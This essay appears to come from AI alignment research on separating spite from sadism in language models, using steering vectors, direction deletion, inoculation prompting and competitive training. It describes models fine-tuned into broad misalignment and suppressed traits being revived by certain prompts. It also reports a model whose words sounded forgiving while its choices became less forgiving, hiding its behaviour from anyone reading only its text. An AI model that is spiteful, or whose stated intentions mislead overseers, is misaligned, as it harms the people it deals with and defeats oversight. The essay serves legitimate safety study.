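Two overlapping traits can still be partly separated. In an invented two-dimensional example, the sadism direction is (1, 0) and the spite direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Activations of (2, 3) have a component of 2 along the sadism direction and 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 along the spite direction.

Deleting the whole spite direction leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which reduces spite to zero but also reduces sadism from 2 to −0.16. Deleting only the part of the spite direction at right angles to sadism, which is (0, 1), leaves (2, 0). Sadism stays at 2, but spite falls only from 3.6 to 1.2, a third of its original value. Neither deletion removes all of the spite while leaving sadism unchanged.

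Side effects in real models can be modest. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. Nervousness and carelessness are much less alike than spite and sadism, though. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, separating the directions for all of the Big Five personality traits by forcing them to be at right angles made steering much weaker, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They think the directions share some structure that the model needs to respond sensibly.

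Ordinary training sometimes affects related traits at different times. In OLMo, the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pre-training. The impolite vector had less effect after fine-tuning on example conversations, but the evil vector's effect weakened only after later training on pairs of better and worse answers. These results measure how easily steering brings out each trait, not how often the model shows it unprompted.

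Berg and Lulla came close to testing spite and sadism separately, because one of their features made Llama slightly more willing to retaliate when they turned it up by itself. But they gave the questionnaire that measures sadistic enjoyment only to versions with several features changed at once, so they can't tell whether that feature also made the model more sadistic.

### Altruism, forgiveness and their opposites

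In the formula for spite, altruism is the same weight with the opposite sign. If a model represented both on one line, subtracting more and more of an altruism vector would make it first selfish and then spiteful. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. In a game where the model divides $100 between itself and another player, it gave away $15 on average without the vector. Adding the altruism vector raised this to as much as $55. Subtracting a little of the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it more generous again.

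Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Their result provides little evidence about spite because the lowest possible gift is $0, which both a selfish player and a spiteful one would choose.

They also made a vector for forgiveness, which is close to the opposite of reactive spite, and tested it in games where another player had behaved badly. Adding it made the model's answers sound more forgiving to another model that rated them in every game. But the model's choices became less forgiving in several of the games, including one where players could pay to punish. After a betrayal, for example, it talked about rebuilding trust and then sent the other player a cautious $30. A developer who looked only at what the model wrote would have concluded that the vector reduced vengefulness.

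A vector for what the model expects of other players was partly distinct from the one for its own behaviour. This complicates any test of revenge, since a model might retaliate less because it now expects better of people, even if it dislikes cheats as much as before. To rule this out, researchers have to tell the model exactly what the other player did and what will happen next.

### Learning one trait from data that shows two

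Developers can try to control which traits a model learns during training, instead of editing it afterwards. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that describes the unwanted trait. It can work even when two traits always appear together. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

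The likely reason is that training changes a model more when the training answer surprises it. The usual measure of surprise is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the answer)

If a model gives a Spanish reply to an English question a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the loss is 0.05, and the model has almost nothing left to learn about replying in Spanish. Capital letters are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

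To teach a model spite without sadism, a researcher could take examples in which the assistant gives up points to make someone suffer and add the instruction "You enjoy other people's pain." But unlike Spanish and capital letters, these traits are related, because a sadist would also be expected to give up points to hurt someone. The instruction would then explain the sacrifice as well as the pleasure, and the model might learn neither trait.

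Results on emergent misalignment suggest that such spillover is common. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in music and art, even though such tastes aren't evil. An instruction that described only the subtle errors in the code also worked. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Even Spanish and capitals didn't separate perfectly. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use capitals less, though this didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

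Unequal inoculation could also make two traits look more different than they are. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), citing an earlier study by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the technique works better when the instruction brings out the trait more strongly. The paper's own instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A model that readily plays a vindictive negotiator but refuses to play a torturer would be easier to inoculate against spite than against sadism, however closely the two traits are related.

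Inoculation can also suppress a trait that developers want. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation instruction only to examples that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour, and also training on a smaller set of clean examples without it. For spite and sadism, the clean examples could show a model retaliating against cheats without appearing to enjoy it.

Inoculation prompting suppresses traits but doesn't remove them. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour produced activations similar to those during inoculated training. Similarity in activations predicted revival better than similarity in wording. The evidence is correlational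 and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, but comparing activations is a good way to choose difficult test prompts.

### Why narrow training spreads

Models often learn something broader than their training data shows, so a developer may not be able to make a model spiteful without also making it sadistic, or train away one trait at a time. According to Tan and colleagues, Turner and colleagues suggest that the general solution may be more "stable" than the narrow one. A narrow solution might be harder to learn because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and when not to.

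In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by changing the learning schedule, which controls how strongly a model adjusts to its examples as training goes on. They tried this on one dataset and found no successful run that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary changes to training won't find narrow solutions, though it doesn't prove that they are rare. Inoculation and the blocked latents in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment did produce narrow solutions, so a model can learn one if something stops it from learning the general one.

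Zhang and colleagues could also predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer a test question from the activations that question produced before fine-tuning. The original model may therefore partly determine which other behaviors the bad training affects. If questions about revenge and questions about cruelty produce similar activations in the original model, training on one is more likely to affect the other. Researchers could measure this similarity with little compute before training anything.

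### Spite that comes from competition

All of these methods assume that malice comes from characters the model learned about in text. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that training incentives can also select for spite. The centre, which studies conflict and other severe harms from advanced AI, defines a spiteful agent as one intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition covers a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and hostility towards a particular group. It is broader than the one used here because it doesn't require the agent to give anything up.

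The simplest route is to reward agents for doing better than others. Suppose a developer trains agents in a game with n players and uses this reward:

reward = own score − (sum of the others' scores) / (n − 1)

This is the formula for spite with b equal to 1 / (n − 1). With two players, b is 1, so an agent that gives up 1 point to lower its rival's score by 3 increases its reward by 2. With five players, b is 0.25, and the same act reduces its reward by 0.25. Rewarding each agent for its own score alone sets b to zero. Suffering isn't part of the reward, so this kind of competition could produce spite without sadism. The agent would be spiteful in the relevant sense only if it kept harming rivals when its reward no longer depended on them.

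Spite can also earn an agent more money because other agents know about it. Suppose one player offers another a share x of $20, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. A spiteful player accepts only if x is at least b × (20 − x), where b is the strength of her spite. That means x must be at least 20b / (1 + b), or $4 when b is 0.25. A purely selfish player would accept $1. A proposer who knows which kind of player she faces will therefore offer the spiteful one more, and training that rewards earnings will favour spite. This advantage disappears if the proposer can't tell spiteful players from selfish ones.

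The centre describes two further routes to spite. A model that learns by imitation may copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. Spite may also be a side effect of training that never tests it. If every agent in a game learns to punish a first betrayal forever, nobody betrays anyone, so the punishment never happens and training never makes it milder. The first accidental betrayal after release could then trigger the punishment.

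If a model learned spite through competitive training, deleting a villain persona might not remove the spite, because the model could have learned to lower rivals' scores without any idea of a villain. But o3-mini sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona when Wang and colleagues merely rewarded it for bad advice. Competitive training might similarly strengthen a vengeful character that the model already knew from fiction. The centre's argument is theoretical, and its evidence is mainly about people, who, for example, take revenge in economic games on partners they know they will never meet again.

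The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes reducing spite by changing the incentives in training. Developers could reward absolute rather than relative performance, replace zero-sum games, filter vengeful behaviour out of human examples, and search for situations that provoke spite in order to penalise it. None of these measures targets sadism, and a model that had learned from stories to enjoy cruelty could keep that preference through all of them. The Center is not confident that developers can reduce spite in a misaligned AI, and it notes that they need tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment.

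### An experiment to separate them

To find out whether spite and sadism can be removed separately, researchers would have to target each in turn and measure both every time. The measurements could come from choices between two outcomes, A and B:

u = own payoff − b × the other's payoff + s × the other's suffering

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (u of A − u of B)))

A computer would fit b (spite), s (sadism) and k (consistency) to several hundred choices. A model that gives up 1 of its 10 points to cut a stranger's 10 points to 4 probably has a b above one sixth. If it gives up 1 point to make the stranger hear a noise that people rate 5 for unpleasantness, its s is probably above 0.2. As in the proposed trial in people, some choices would change only the stranger's payoff and others only the stranger's distress.

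The researchers would repeat the choices with a player who has cheated the model. In one version the game continues, so punishment might deter more cheating. In the other, the cheater will never play again or learn why the money disappeared. A model that punishes only in the first version is protecting itself, while one that punishes in both is vengeful.

Next, researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on examples of spite without suffering, sadism without any loss to the assistant, both together, and matched harmless behavior. If training on spite also raised s, the traits would be linked in learning. Domingues and colleagues offer a useful example for this stage because they report each fine-tuned model's general ability, coherence and refusals alongside its misalignment. They also cite evidence that the usual misalignment score shifts substantially when different judges grade the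 same answers. Numerical choices avoid this problem.

The researchers would then calculate a direction for spite and one for sadism and delete each from the copy trained on both. Each possible way the model could represent the two traits should lead to a different result.

| Arrangement | Delete the spite direction | Delete the sadism direction |
|---|---|---|
| One shared factor | Both traits disappear | Both traits disappear |
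| A shared part and specific parts | Spite disappears, sadism falls | Sadism disappears, spite falls |
| Separate traits | Only spite disappears | Only sadism disappears |
| Sadism feeds spite | Only spite disappears | Sadism disappears, spite falls |

The researchers would also delete an equally active but unrelated direction, and the direction for liking cheese, to measure how much of any change was general damage. In a second round, they would delete only the part of the spite direction at right angles to the sadism direction, and vice versa, as in the worked example. To check whether a trait had been removed or only suppressed, they would repeat every test with prompts that produce activations like those during training, and again after a little more bad training. They should also check that the model can still write a sadistic character and recognise a cruel message.

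This is much easier than the equivalent trial in people, which might need thousands of participants in each group. With 1,000 choices, the standard error of the rate at which a model picks the harmful option is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The bigger risk is that results differ between fine-tuning runs, so researchers should train each version several times, in more than one family of models.

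To test the argument about competition, researchers could train one more group of copies by rewarding them for beating rivals in games with no villains or insults in the text. They would check that b had risen in new games where beating rivals earned nothing, then delete the subspace that Nadaf's method finds in the original model. If b stayed high, the spite would not depend on the villain character, and developers would have to change the incentives or find another direction to delete. If b fell, competition would have produced spite through a character already in the original model, and the same deletion might remove spite from both sources.
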